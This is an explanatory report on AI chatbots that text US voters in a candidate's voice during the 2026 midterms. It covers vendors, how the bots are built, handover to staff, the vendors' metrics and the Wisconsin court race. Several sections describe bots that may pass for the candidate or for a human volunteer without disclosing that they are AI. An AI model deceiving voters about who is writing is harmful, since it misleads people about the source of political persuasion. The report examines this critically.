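# AI bots that text voters in a candidate's voice in the 2026 US midterms

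## Campaign texting and the reports of July 2026

In the run-up to the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, some candidates and political groups used bots to hold text conversations with voters. These bots answer messages without a person writing each reply. They use a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text that writes replies in ordinary language, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The practice drew national attention on 12 July, when Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, reported for NPR, the US public radio network, that companies were training bots to sound like candidates and converse with thousands of potential voters at once.

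### How campaigns came to rely on texts

Two early uses of texting in US elections involved little conversation. Around 2010 Melissa Michelson, a political scientist at Menlo College in California, worked with election officials in San Mateo County to send unsolicited texts to registered voters. Turnout went up, and other researchers asked to repeat the test. In 2012 the Federal Election Commission allowed campaigns to collect donations by text, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *How the 2020 Presidential Race Became the ‘Texting Election’*.

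Campaign texting became a two-way conversation with Bernie Sanders's 2016 presidential campaign, which popularised peer-to-peer texting, a form of mass texting in which a volunteer or staff member sends each message and answers replies by hand. The volunteer uses a platform that takes voters' names, phone numbers and locations from public and private databases and fills in a prepared greeting. The greeting opens with the volunteer's name and comes from a real phone number, so the voter can reply. Daniel Souweine, who ran the Sanders texting programme, told Smithsonian Magazine that he once had to text 100,000 people in seven states to ask them to knock on doors in Iowa, and that 5% said yes. He attributed much of the method's power to recipients getting "the feeling like someone just texted you."

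In 2018, a person usually sent each campaign text. A Time reporter watched Eleni Kounalakis, then running for lieutenant governor of California, sit on a couch with a stylus and text an introduction to about one voter per second. Tech for Campaigns, a nonprofit that helps Democrats with digital marketing, counted 350 million texts sent by Democratic campaigns and allied groups through the two largest Democratic texting platforms in that cycle, six times as many as in 2016 and 2017.

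The market for campaign texting grew sharply in 2020, as the pandemic nearly stopped door-to-door canvassing and regulators settled a legal doubt. Texting platforms had feared that a 1991 law restricting automatic dialling systems covered them. In June 2020 the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, ruled that a platform is not an autodialler if a person must actively dial each text, in practice by pressing "send", as The Regulatory Review's *The Rise of the Political Text Message* (2020) explains. Donald Trump's campaign alone expected to send more than a billion texts by Election Day, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Getting Lots Of Political Messages On Your Phone?* (2020).

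The older ways of reaching voters had been weakening for years before the pandemic. Preliminary results from a federal health survey, published in Blumberg and Luke's *Wireless Substitution*, showed that a little over one in ten American homes had no landline in the last six months of 2005. In the second half of 2023, 76.0% of adults lived in homes with only mobile phones, according to a later round of the same survey (Blumberg and Luke, 2024, *Wireless Substitution*). Even among people aged 65 and over, whom campaigns court heavily, more than half had a mobile but no landline at home. Josh Justice, chief executive of the peer-to-peer texting company Peerly, gave Javaid two further reasons. He said that people have grown wary of opening the door to strangers, and that on social media the platform owns the relationship between candidate and voter. Justice has a commercial interest in texting,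 but the decline of landlines, at least, is well documented.

Political texting has clearly increased, but the total number of texts is less certain. Axios' *Why political campaigns won't stop texting you* (2024) reported that Americans received 15 billion political texts in 2022, up 158% on the year before, while political calls fell by 57%. Those figures come from Robokiller, a company that sells call and text blocking. *Political texts are surging in 2026* (Mesmer, 2026) reported that the number had reached "the tens of billions" by October 2026. An estimate of 3 billion for the 2020 cycle covered both peer-to-peer texts and robocalls, so the figures are not directly comparable.

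Voters can do little to stop campaign texts. Both parties buy data, including mobile numbers, to build their voter files, the databases that hold voters' contact details, voting history and notes from earlier contacts. Replying "stop" should take a number off one campaign's texting list, but Drusch (2026) reported in *‘There’s no way to stop them’* that the number stays in the voter file, where later campaigns and outside groups can find it.

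### Forerunners, 2023 and 2024

Answering voters' questions is the bottleneck in peer-to-peer texting. A volunteer can send a prepared greeting in a second, but answering a question about property tax requires knowing the candidate's position and having time to type it. Older automated systems could only offer canned responses or a menu. A large language model composes a new reply to each message, so nobody has to anticipate the question. A campaign loads the model with approved material and instructs it in how to engage voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026).

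The first campaign to try an AI bot on voters at scale used phone calls, not texts. In December 2023 Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for a US House seat in central Pennsylvania, announced that an AI caller named "Ashley", made by the start-up Civox, was phoning likely primary voters. It had completed more than 1,000 calls by then, according to an Associated Press story on iNFOnews. In a demonstration for the AP, Ashley disclosed that it was an AI and was recording the call, and it accurately described Daniels's positions on health care and education. When asked about snacks, it called Cheetos "health-conscious". Civox had chosen a machine-like voice because people in its internal tests preferred one.

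Ashley already had several features of the 2026 bots. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Pa. congressional candidate became the first in the world* reported that campaign staff could read transcripts of the calls, look for common themes and follow up with the voter, and that Ashley offered contact with a real person when it had no answer. Daniels used the tool because it let a candidate without large donors afford to reach voters early. Neither she nor Civox would say what it cost. Her spokesperson called the response mixed, with some people talking at length and many giving one-word answers, as they might to a bank's phone system.

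Ashley spoke about Daniels under its own name, but other campaigns had the software speak as the candidate. In the 2024 cycle, the presidential campaigns of Francis Suarez, Dean Phillips and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. offered voters chatbot avatars of their candidates, according to *Promise and Peril* (Jackson and Harper, 2025), a study based on 20 interviews with consultants, vendors and others. OpenAI suspended the Phillips and Kennedy chatbots, and Kennedy's returned after his campaign switched to another model provider. None of these campaigns won, but Jackson and Harper noted that all of them got wide media coverage for the attempt, which may have been part of the appeal.

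### What NPR reported on 12 July 2026

The texting bots of 2026 combined the two lines of experiment. They contacted voters directly, as Ashley had, and some versions answered as the candidate. Deseret News (2026) described one of the companies, Convos, in early May, before NPR reported the story. Javaid's NPR piece went out to public radio stations across the country and covered both the rival companies and their critics.

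She quoted eight people. Three sell AI texting: Aaron Sheeks, chief executive of Akillion; Tom Carroll, chief executive of Convos; and Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector Political. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, runs the Center for Campaign Innovation, a nonprofit that urges campaigns on the right to adopt new tools. Three were doubtful: Justice of Peerly; Nathan Rifkin, co-chief executive of Scale to Win, which does organising and fundraising for progressives; and Jessica Alter, co-founder of Tech for Campaigns. The eighth was a voter, Stefanie Party of Cleveland, who was receiving up to five political texts a day and found them very annoying. Nearly everyone quoted had a professional stake in how campaigns reach voters, and some of the critics were competitors of the companies selling AI texting.

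They described a process in which a person writes and sends a first message inviting a reply, and the AI takes over if the voter answers. Wilson said a person handles this first step in almost all cases. Carroll said that Convos coaches campaigns to open with a sentence, an introduction and a question, and that its bots then respond within 30 seconds in any language. The bots also record what each voter wants, and campaigns use the information to shape later messages. Having a person send the first message fits the 2020 ruling, which depended on whether a human sends each text, though Wilson did not give that as the reason.

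The figures on scale all came from the sellers. Carroll said Convos had worked with 10 campaigns in 2025, its first year, and was about halfway to a target of more than 100 for 2026. Santalucia said Vector Political had sent 2.5 million texts during the year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. Javaid also gave a response rate, the share of people texted who reply, of 5 to 10%, and wrote that 10 to 20% of those who reply exchange ten or more texts. These numbers are compatible if every text went to a different person and Vector counts only the long exchanges as conversations. On that reading, about one text in a hundred led to a long exchange. The rate per voter was higher if many of the 2.5 million texts were repeat messages or the bot's own replies, but Santalucia's figures are not detailed enough to tell.

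Javaid wrote that it was difficult to establish how many campaigns were using the technology, and she named no client campaign. Sellers told her that their clients were reluctant to go public, partly to protect their methods and partly, Santalucia admitted, because nobody knew how people would react. She also printed no exchange between a voter and a bot answering in a candidate's voice. This is a serious gap, because the central claim, that the bots sound like candidates, rests on general description. Readers cannot tell whether a bot wrote "I" to mean the candidate, or what it said when a voter asked who was texting.

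On 30 October, CBS News named one client, Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the US House in West Virginia. Parsi described himself as "personally pretty against AI" and said becoming a client was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign. Javaid's sources had said that Republicans were adopting AI faster than Democrats. Parsi's case does not refute that, since the campaigns willing to talk to reporters are a poor guide to which campaigns are buying.

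### From "sound like" to "impersonating"

NPR's story ran under at least three headlines on the day it appeared. Some stations used the one about ethical concerns. WCBE in Columbus, Ohio, used *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, followed by a warning that an AI bot could be behind them, and KSFR in Santa Fe used *Campaign text messages could soon get more effective — and annoying*. None of these three headlines included an accusation of impersonation. The summary line on the WCBE and KSFR pages began "Taught to sound like a candidate".

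The word "impersonating" came from the headline of Prior (2026), *AI Bots Are Impersonating Political Candidates In Midterm Text Message Campaigns*, which the website Foreign Policy Journal published on the afternoon of 12 July. Every quotation in the piece also appears in Javaid's NPR story, and Prior added no reporting of his own on any bot or campaign. Below the headline he kept close to NPR's wording, writing that the platforms train bots "to sound like the candidates themselves". He also made two other important changes. He wrote that campaigns "across the United States" were deploying bots, where Javaid had written that platforms were training them, and he left out her caution that the number of campaigns was hard to establish.

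Impersonating a candidate means leading the voter to believe that the candidate is writing. A bot that "sounds like" a candidate may do this, or it may use the candidate's positions and phrasing while stating in its first line that it is an AI. Javaid's reporting does not show which was more common, so it cannot support Prior's headline as a general description, though some bots may have fitted it.

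### Three things a voter might meet

Voters who answered a campaign's text in 2026 could have been writing to bots that presented themselves in quite different ways, and much of the confusion comes from treating all these bots as the same. The NPR story contains traces of each kind.

Akillion, Sheeks's company, and the texting firm Subtext sell IONCandidate, a bot that answers voters' texts in a candidate's voice. It is built around a candidate persona, the set of positions, record, approved wording and tone that makes the bot answer as that candidate would. The bot replies at once, and Subtext advertises it as needing no "manual oversight". Such a bot may or may not say that it is an AI. The vendor's announcement is good evidence of what was on sale, but it doesn't show what any campaign sent.

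Some bots present themselves as virtual assistants for a campaign or group. Defend Our Courts, a group supporting Chris Taylor's election to the Wisconsin Supreme Court, used what Wisconsin Public Radio called an AI-powered virtual assistant to text voters it had identified as undecided. The group told the station that more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 responded. That response rate of around 1% is well below the 5 to 10% in the NPR story, though undecided voters in a court race may be less likely to reply. Convos has also called its product an "AI virtual assistant." In Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, a Convos representative said the company encourages clients to disclose the AI in the starter text. Clients can decide whether to do so, except in the few states whose laws require disclosure.

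A bot can pass for a human volunteer without making a false statement. After a decade of peer-to-peer texting, voters expect a message that opens with a first name and a campaign's name to come from a person. If a staff member sends such a message and a bot answers the reply, the voter has no reason to notice the change unless told. Carroll's sales line to Javaid, that Convos offers "the greatest volunteer you've ever had", describes the bot's job and does not prove that any bot posed as a person. Neither Javaid nor Prior reported a specific case of this.

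## How a bot is made to answer for a candidate

Akillion and Subtext announced IONCandidate on 23 June 2026. Akillion supplies the AI, and Subtext, which also sells texting services to newsrooms, musicians and sports teams, supplies the system that sends and receives the messages. IONCandidate is the clearest public example of a candidate-voiced bot, meaning one that replies in the candidate's manner or first person, because the two companies openly sell it as one. Their announcement is a sales document with little technical detail, but it describes most of the steps in handling a voter's message.

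### What "trained" means

The product centers on a candidate persona, which Subtext described as "trained on" the campaign's official platform, voting record and approved messaging. Convos, which launched as PubSent, asks each new client for candidate biographies, platforms, policies and event information and trains an AI agent on them, according to Campaigns & Elections. Its material for the Wisconsin court race included Chris Taylor's voting history and the election details voters asked about, Deseret News reported.

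A company could fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on examples, here the candidate's speeches, to adjust its numerical weights until it writes in the same style. Alternatively, the company can leave the model unchanged and store the campaign's documents. Each time a voter writes, the software sends the model instructions on how to answer, the passages relevant to the question, and the conversation so far, and the model uses this text to write its reply. If the candidate changes position, staff edit a document and the next reply reflects the edit. A fine-tuned model would need another round of training and might still produce the old answer.

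The evidence suggests that the bots draw their answers from documents supplied to the model. The CBS News account uses the phrase "loaded with" approved material. Tech Talks Daily (2026), a podcast that interviewed Carroll of Convos, referred to "campaign-approved knowledge bases", and a knowledge base is normally a store of documents that a model consults. In the trade press, Mitchell (2026) wrote in *aKillion & Subtext launch AI texting tool for campaigns* that IONCandidate's persona was "built from" the campaign's material, though he was paraphrasing the announcement and may not have intended a different meaning when he changed the verb. The bots may also have had some fine-tuning for tone.

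Convos's models cannot literally be "trained entirely" on a candidate's website, past remarks or talking points, as Deseret News wrote. That is too little text for a model to learn to write fluent English, let alone answer in any language, as Carroll promises. In Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), Carroll similarly said that Convos relies solely on its client's data, in contrast to ChatGPT and Gemini, which use large language models to create new content. Most likely, a general-purpose model writes the sentences using facts from the client, which would reconcile these descriptions with the CBS account.

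The difference matters when a voter asks about something the campaign's documents do not cover. The model can then draw on its original training or make something up, unless the software prevents it. Convos uses "multiple validation checks" to reduce misinformation, according to Tech Talks Daily, whose summary does not explain what the checks compare or how often they catch an error.

Subtext named no underlying model for IONCandidate, and neither Javaid nor Wisconsin Public Radio reported one for the rival products. Javaid described Akillion as a platform that lets people run their own large language models or bots, which could mean that clients choose the model or could just be loose wording. Unless the model is named, outsiders cannot look up how often it makes factual errors or tell which provider's rules apply. A provider can switch off such a bot in the middle of a campaign, as OpenAI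 did when it suspended two candidates' chatbots in the 2024 cycle.

### From the starter text to the answer

An exchange begins with the starter text, the message that invites a reply. Wilson told Javaid that a person nearly always sends it, but Campaigns & Elections reported that Convos's AI agent sends the starter texts once the client has supplied its material. Both accounts could be right if a staff member approves the wording and the software then sends the texts. The difference matters because federal regulators' 2020 ruling on autodiallers depended on who sends each text. Subtext's description starts when "a constituent texts in". Its main success story is an outreach campaign of nearly 71,000 texts, but it did not explain who or what sent them.

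Some voters write back, and Carroll listed the main kinds of reply in Campaigns & Elections' *Political SMS Solved Scale. But Not Replies*. Some voters ask where their polling place is, some dispute a policy, and some want the texts to stop but don't use the standard keyword. Occasionally a reply raises a safety or legal concern. The software therefore has to sort each message before answering it, a step that Subtext calls "qualifying intent".

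If a voter asks whether the candidate would keep a rural hospital open, a system that works from supplied documents finds what the candidate has said about hospitals, and the model drafts a few sentences from it. IONCandidate phrases them as the candidate would. Convos's bot in Wisconsin used much the same kind of material but answered as a virtual assistant. The difference may be only a line or two of instructions, which would make it more the client's decision than a feature of the technology.

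Speed is one of Convos's selling points, but Carroll warned in an article for Campaigns & Elections that a rushed answer in a heated race can do more damage than no answer. He was writing about overstretched staff, but the warning also applies to software that answers a hostile question in half a minute without anyone reading the draft.

The bot usually does more than answer questions. *The Impact*, the newsletter of MFStrategies, a consultancy that promoted Convos under its earlier name, advertised agents that steer people towards donating, volunteering, attending an event or voting. In *AI Is Changing What Campaigns Should Expect From Voter Outreach* (2026), Andrew Missey, the company's co-founder and chief technology officer, wrote that a request is far more likely to succeed after some rapport, because by then it feels like "a natural next step instead of a cold ask". He offered no data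 for this, though the idea is familiar in fundraising. A helpful answer to the voter's hospital question may therefore also be preparation for a request for money.

Carroll told Deseret News that anyone Convos has texted can write to the same number at any time during the rest of the campaign and get an immediate answer.

### Handing over to staff, and stopping

Subtext promised that the persona requires "no staff training or manual oversight", and in the next sentence that the platform routes sensitive or complex conversations to a human staffer when needed. These promises are compatible only if "oversight" means reading each reply before it goes out. In that case, staff see only the conversations the software selects, unless someone goes through the records. They might see an angry message about abortion, but they probably would not see a confident but wrong answer about polling hours,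 because the question does not seem sensitive or complex.

Handover also requires someone on duty who knows the candidate's positions well enough to take over mid-conversation. The announcement doesn't state how many conversations went to staff, how the software selects them, or whether voters learn that a person has taken over. Mitchell quoted an unnamed campaign adviser as saying that the AI "handles the frontline engagement and data collection" while the team concentrates on strategy. That suggests handovers took little of the team's time, but the sellers supplied the testimonial.

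Convos also sorts conversations for staff. It puts urgent ones first, according to Tech Talks Daily, and MFStrategies advertised that its labels show a campaign who needs human follow-up. This follow-up may have little to do with safety, since the person staff should call could be a likely volunteer as easily as a voter with a complaint. A small campaign may have to choose between them. In Missey's example, 100,000 texts bring 20,000 replies. If 2% of those needed a person, staff would have to take over 400 conversations. But the example's 20% response rate is at least double any rate the companies have reported from actual campaigns.

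Vector Political's arrangements are the least documented of the three. Santalucia told Javaid that some people talk to its agent "for hours", but Javaid's story doesn't cover when staff step in.

Any texting system can detect when a voter replies "stop", and a language model can help with less standard refusals, such as "lose my number". Missey told Campaigns & Elections that Convos honours opt-outs and can recognise from context that somebody wants no more messages. Campaigns have a financial reason to handle opt-outs correctly, since federal law governs them and, as Carroll noted in Campaigns & Elections, phone carriers scrutinise how senders process them. The software may still miss a sarcastic refusal, or drop a voter who only wanted the other party's texts to stop. Neither founder gave an error rate.

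### What the campaign keeps

IONCandidate saves every exchange to the person's entry in the voter file, according to Subtext. The software also labels the sentiment of incoming messages, and campaigns use the results to sort voters into audiences for later messages. Convos labels sentiment, topics and level of support, according to MFStrategies. After one exchange, the voter who asked about the hospital might appear in the file as undecided and worried about health care, and the next text might open with hospitals. A volunteer in a peer-to-peer programme could record those two facts by hand, but the bot automatically keeps the whole conversation, including anything the voter mentioned about an illness, a job or a family member.

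Subtext contrasted this with "demographic proxies", meaning guesses about people's views from their age, address and similar data. What a voter writes about hospitals is indeed better evidence of that voter's concerns than a postcode. Sheeks, Akillion's chief executive, also described the product as collecting "real polling data automatically", but its records are a poor basis for estimating how many people in a district hold a view. A pollster tries to draw a sample that represents the electorate and asks everyone the same questions. Here the campaign chooses whom to text, a small percentage reply, and software deployed for one candidate both conducts the conversation and classifies the opinions. A campaign can still use the records to see which subjects come up, and Carroll told Deseret News that Convos reports the most common questions, concerns and frustrations to its clients.

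Subtext's announcement left two other points unclear. It wrote that targeting and engagement become "smarter" as conversations accumulate. This could mean only that each client's file grows, or that Akillion uses voters' messages to improve a product it sells to other clients. Subtext also pitched the software to super PACs, which can raise unlimited sums and are formally independent of the candidates they support. It did not explain how a super PAC would get a persona that the candidate had approved.

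### Vector's figures

Vector's total of 20,000 to 30,000 conversations can mean two things, depending on how many people its 2.5 million texts reached. Javaid gave rates without naming a source. If each text went to a different person, those rates work out as follows, where a long exchange is one of ten or more texts.

| Response rate | People who replied | Long exchanges, if 10% of repliers | Long exchanges, if 20% of repliers |
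|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 125,000 | 12,500 | 25,000 |
| 10% | 250,000 | 25,000 | 50,000 |

On this assumption, four to twelve times as many people replied as had what Vector calls a "conversation", so Vector must use the term for much more than a reply. A minimum of about ten texts would be consistent with Vector's total, which falls within the range for long exchanges.

The assumption that each text went to a different person may be wrong, because campaigns often text the same people repeatedly. If Vector counts any reply as a conversation and 5 to 10% of people replied, then 20,000 to 30,000 repliers means it texted between 200,000 and 600,000 people about four to twelve times each, which is quite plausible over half a year. Deseret News also counted replies as conversations when it reported Convos's results in Wisconsin, describing the voters who "responded" as "conversations". Vector's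 total comes to between 0.8 and 1.2 conversations per hundred texts, close to the Wisconsin response rate, so the two companies may be counting the same thing.

Vector's bot and Convos may be related products. Santalucia signed a year-end message in *The Impact* as chief executive of MFStrategies, the consultancy that promoted Convos (Santalucia, 2025). His name and line of work match those of Vector's partner. If he is the same man, Vector's bot could run on Convos's software, though the shared name does not establish that.

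Vector's total could mean that 20,000 to 30,000 people had a substantial exchange with a bot, or only that this many sent at least one reply, and some of those replies may have said only "who is this?" Even a long exchange is hard to interpret. Missey argued that campaigns should pay less attention to reach and more to engagement and the quality of conversation. That is reasonable, but someone who spends an hour trying to trick the bot into an embarrassing statement also counts as highly engaged.

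### IONCandidate's figures

Subtext described one campaign in some detail, for an unnamed client it called "D.C.-focused". The campaign sent nearly 71,000 texts and had a 2% response rate, with opt-outs below 1%. Nearly 14% of "those who engaged" became donors, and the campaign received 115 contributions.

A 2% response to 71,000 texts is about 1,420 replies. If 14% of those people had donated, there would have been about 199 donors, but there were only 115 contributions. So the people who "engaged" must be a smaller group than the people who replied. If each donor gave once, the 115 donors were 14% of about 820 engaged people, and the group was smaller if some gave more than once.

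Subtext did not define either term, but opt-outs could account for the other 600 replies. Six hundred opt-outs would be about 0.85% of the texts, which fits the reported "less than 1%". In that case, more than four in ten replies were requests to stop, and only about 1.2% of the texts led to any real engagement. The donation rate drops from 14% to about 8% when measured against all 1,420 replies, and the campaign received one contribution for roughly every 600 texts sent. The company gave neither the sum raised nor the cost of the campaign, so a prospective client could not work out whether the campaign made money.

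The headline response rate was higher, at 4.77%, which Subtext described as a peak and as nearly five times the industry standard. That implies a standard of about 1%, but the announcement gives no source for it. A peak is the best result from an unstated number of attempts, and the one campaign with published details did less than half as well. The announcement's table of results omits the word "peak" and gives the figure as "4.7x Higher". Javaid reported a higher range, 5 to 10%, probably because companies count replies in different ways, and comparisons between their rates mean little until they publish their definitions.

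Subtext credited the "AI-managed conversational approach" with an unsubscribe rate of 0.23%, but that figure is for email, calculated from the 99.77% email list retention in its table. For texts it gave only a ceiling of 1%. It also wrote that email sent alongside the texting beat industry benchmarks by over 700%. The click-through rate was 6.04% against a benchmark of 0.83%, which is about 7.3 times as high, or about 630% better. That is still a large difference, but the people on a campaign's email list may be committed supporters who would click anyway. Mike Donoghue, Subtext's chief executive, cited a 98% open rate for texts, but senders of ordinary text messages can see only whether a message arrived, not whether anyone read it. Carroll, who sells a competing product, conceded in Campaigns & Elections that high open rates are no measure of how well a campaign handles the replies.

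### Why a comparison group matters

The companies' figures are reasonable evidence that the software works in the basic sense that it sends texts, some people answer, and some of those people give money. But none of the companies reported what similar voters did without the bot, so we can't tell from these figures how much it added. Some of the 115 contributions would probably have arrived after an ordinary text with a donation link. Good targeting could also explain much of the result, since the client chose its audience with care, as Subtext itself emphasised. Subtext also claims that trust built by text has a "direct correlation" with better results in other channels, but people who answer a campaign's texts are already more interested in the campaign and would be more likely to open its emails even if no bot had written to them.

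A campaign could test the bot's effect on donations fairly cheaply. It would divide its list at random, send everyone the same starter text, and use the bot to reply to one half and volunteers or canned messages to reply to the other. Any difference in donations beyond what chance would produce could be attributed to the bot. A list of 71,000 is just large enough to detect a big effect on giving, and a smaller effect would require a longer list. If the 115 contributions had split 68 to 47 in the bot's favour, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twenty.

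Testing the effect on votes is harder. A campaign could use public records of who voted to compare turnout in the two halves, but the ballot is secret. To learn whether the bot changed anyone's choice of candidate, the campaign would have to survey both halves, including the great majority who never replied.

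## The case for letting bots answer voters

Campaigns can send millions of texts but still struggle to handle the replies, and supporters of texting bots start from that problem. Four people have made most of the public case for having software answer. Three of them sell the software: Tom Carroll of Convos, Marty Santalucia of Vector Political and Aaron Sheeks of Akillion. The fourth, Eric Wilson, trains Republican strategists and candidates to use AI. They argue mainly that the conversations benefit voters and campaigns, which could be true even if the companies' response rates are weak evidence.

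### An answer to the question the voter asked

Carroll presents the bot as a service to the voters it texts. "We're just as much a tool for the voter," he told Deseret News. Someone who wants to know a candidate's position on a local tax can text the bot and get a reply in about half a minute, instead of searching the candidate's website, phoning an office that may be closed, or waiting for a public event. Sheeks, who described his goal as putting "the microphone back in the hand of the voter", told Javaid that a "trained AI employee" can discuss police reform, education or tax changes with voters.

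The argument is strongest where volunteers are hardest to find. Few campaigns can promise that a volunteer who reads Vietnamese will be on duty when a voter writes in Vietnamese at eleven at night. There is also a good case for letting bots answer practical questions, such as where to vote. Subtext noted that redistricting, relocated polling sites and changing voter rolls left campaigns less time to inform people in 2026. A voter whose polling place has moved is better off with the right address, whichever candidate paid for the text. A wrong address could keep that person from voting, so the benefit depends on how often the bot is right.

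Andrew Missey, Carroll's co-founder, contrasted this with the usual campaign text, a "big block of information followed by a link". He also told Campaigns & Elections that, anecdotally, some people ask more questions and talk for longer when they know an AI is answering. Carroll argued in Deseret News that personalised outreach will only work if campaigns are open about using AI. If they are right, disclosing the AI would do a campaign little harm, but the evidence so far is an anecdote from someone who sells the bots.

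Voters can already put political questions to ChatGPT or Gemini, so a campaign's own bot has to offer something more. The consultant Matt Lusty told Deseret News that in 2024 he asked ChatGPT whom to vote for as a "MAGA Republican", and it recommended a candidate based on a Donald Trump endorsement that the candidate did not have. A bot that works from the campaign's documents should at least get its candidate's endorsements right. But general chatbots have improved a great deal since 2024, and they are not run by anyone in the race. Voters are probably better off asking the campaign's bot what a candidate promises and a general chatbot whether to believe those promises.

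### Hearing from more people

"We're listening at a scale that campaigns have never listened at before," Santalucia told Javaid. Canvassers usually record a few details at each door, and pollsters ask questions they have chosen in advance. In a text conversation, voters can raise issues the campaign didn't think to ask about, such as the closing of a clinic. Subtext promises thousands of these conversations at once. After interviewing Carroll, the host of Tech Talks Daily described technology that helps people "listen at scale rather than talk louder".

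It is less clear what campaigns do with what they hear. A candidate who learns about the clinic could take up the issue, which would give the voters who mentioned it some influence. Or the campaign could keep its platform the same and just mention the clinic in its next text to those voters. Carroll told Deseret News that campaigns need to deliver "personalization at scale", which sounds more like tailoring the message than changing the policy. Javaid, Wisconsin Public Radio and Deseret News reported no case of a candidate changing position because of what a bot collected. The bots probably let campaigns hear from more people, but voters benefit only if someone acts on what they say.

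### What a small campaign can afford

Wilson told Javaid that generative AI "helps campaigns do more with less". Carroll made a more ambitious case when he introduced an early version of Convos on the website Product Hunt and asked people to try to break it. He wrote in *PubSent* that the software was especially good for local candidates and could become "the tool that empowers people without traditional backing to rise up".

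People who don't sell texting software have made a similar argument. *AI and the Future of American Politics*, an essay on security technologist Bruce Schneier's website, predicted that AI would make the biggest difference to challengers in safe seats, who would gain both a useful tool and a way to get their race into the headlines. One example is Jason Palmer, a little-known challenger to Joe Biden who won the 2024 Democratic primary in American Samoa while making heavy use of AI avatars. Fewer than a hundred people voted, so his win is better evidence that AI attracts headlines than that it wins votes. There is also some evidence that AI saves staff time. *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025), also on Schneier's website, cited a claim by Tech for Campaigns that AI cut the time it spent drafting fundraising messages by a third in the 2024 cycle.

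Javaid, Wisconsin Public Radio and Deseret News all quoted Carroll, but none of them reported what a texting bot costs, so it is hard to judge whether one is cheap. The saving also depends on how many people reply. If a candidate for town council texts 5,000 people and 1% answer, handling the 50 replies is an evening's work. At the same reply rate, a campaign that texts a million people gets 10,000 replies and needs a large team or a bot.

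The software therefore saves the most labour for whoever sends the most texts. Subtext accordingly pitched it to super PACs as a way to move money from "operational overhead" into buying media. A small campaign may still gain a lot if the candidate has a day job or cannot answer in Spanish. But a better-funded opponent can buy the same bot, so lower costs do not by themselves narrow the gap between them.

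### The Wisconsin Supreme Court race

The best-documented deployment took place before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election on 7 April 2026, between Chris Taylor, a liberal judge and former Democratic legislator, and Maria Lazar, a conservative. Convos's client was Defend Our Courts, a Democratic-aligned political action committee. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that the group raised $5 million in 2025 to support three Pennsylvania Supreme Court justices, all of whom won.

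Joe Bachman, who co-founded the group and is managing partner of Polaris Strategy Group, turned to Convos after seeing that most residents were still undecided less than two months before the vote. PBS Wisconsin discussed a poll with the same finding and contrasted it with the intense state Supreme Court races of 2023 and 2025. Control of the court was not at stake this time, because liberals would have kept a 4-3 majority even if Taylor had lost. Her victory gave them a 5-2 majority.

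Wisconsin Public Radio did not report how Defend Our Courts determined that the more than 1.1 million people it texted were undecided. A poll can show that most people are undecided but not which people, so the group probably relied on estimates from voter data for many of the names. It received the roughly 10,000 replies in less than three weeks, according to Deseret News. Neither outlet reported what the group paid.

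The group's stated aim was to help voters "make an informed decision". Bachman spoke of inviting people to a conversation and educating them, and Carroll described the bot as a modern form of grassroots organising. The group also wanted Taylor to win. Combining these aims is not unusual, since volunteers who knock on doors also inform people in the hope of persuading them. But the bot was supplied with one side's material, so it was a poor source for the best arguments for Lazar.

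Carroll told Wisconsin Public Radio that grassroots groups had always wanted to do this, "but at a scale that just has not been possible". That seems somewhat overstated, judging by the Wisconsin numbers. Ten thousand replies over twenty days is 500 a day. If each took a volunteer five minutes, that would take about 42 hours a day, or fourteen people on three-hour shifts. A well-organised campaign could manage those hours, but it would have more trouble finding fourteen well-briefed people every day at short notice, and they could not answer everyone within 30 seconds.

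A spokesperson for Taylor's campaign told Wisconsin Public Radio that it "can't control the activity of outside groups in this race" and that voters should "independently examine" the candidates. This weakens the argument about listening, at least when an outside group runs the bot. A voter who described a worry to the virtual assistant was telling Defend Our Courts, and neither Wisconsin Public Radio nor Deseret News reported that such worries reached Taylor.

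### Why Taylor's win is not evidence for the bot

Taylor won easily, but she had large advantages unrelated to Convos. By late February, AdImpact, a firm that tracks political advertising, had counted $1.4 million in media purchases by her campaign and $142,000 by Lazar's, according to WisPolitics' *Taylor touts her work with sexual assault, domestic violence survivors* (2026). The state Democratic Party's release, WisDems' *Chris Taylor launches first Supreme Court ad with big funding edge* (2026), reported that she had raised $820,000 in the latest reporting period to Lazar's $190,000, and that she had more than 10,000 donors at the start of the year to Lazar's 357. The party had an incentive to publicize the gap, but AdImpact's spending figures also show a large one. Taylor's side also told PBS Wisconsin that tens of thousands of people had knocked on doors, made calls and written postcards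 for the campaign.

The conversations were also too few to explain a lopsided result. Even if all 10,000 people who replied had planned to vote for Lazar and the bot had switched them all to Taylor, the margin would have moved by 20,000 votes, which is at most two percentage points if a million or more people voted. The true effect must have been far smaller, since some of those people already leaned towards Taylor and others would not have voted.

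The starter text may have influenced some of the million or so people who never replied, but an ordinary mass text could have done the same, so that would not be a reason to buy a bot. Neither Wisconsin Public Radio nor Deseret News reported a randomised comparison that could separate the effect of the starter text from the effect of the bot's replies.

### Ace Parsi and the other named campaigns

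Ace Parsi's reasons for using AI texting deserve some weight because he had no software to sell and disliked the technology. Parsi, the Democratic nominee in West Virginia's Second District, was running against the Republican incumbent, Riley Moore, in a strongly Republican state. CBS News reported that he had drafted a legislative proposal to block new data centres that lack the support of constituents. He still decided to let chatbots text voters, because his campaign puts so much emphasis on making people "feel seen and listened to" and he came to see AI as "another tool" for doing that.

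Texting fitted the way Parsi already campaigned. The Intelligencer's *Ace Parsi Wants To Represent All West Virginians* (2026) described him travelling across the state to talk to Democrats, Republicans and independents, as he had done since the three-way primary. One candidate can meet only a small part of a congressional district in person. If his staff read voters' messages to the bot and he took them into account, the software extended those conversations. If nobody read the messages, voters may have wrongly felt that the campaign was listening.

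Parsi's two positions on AI can be reconciled, because a candidate may want local people to have a say over data centres and still use software that runs in existing ones. He also fits the prediction about challengers in safe seats quite well, including the national news coverage in the last week of the campaign.

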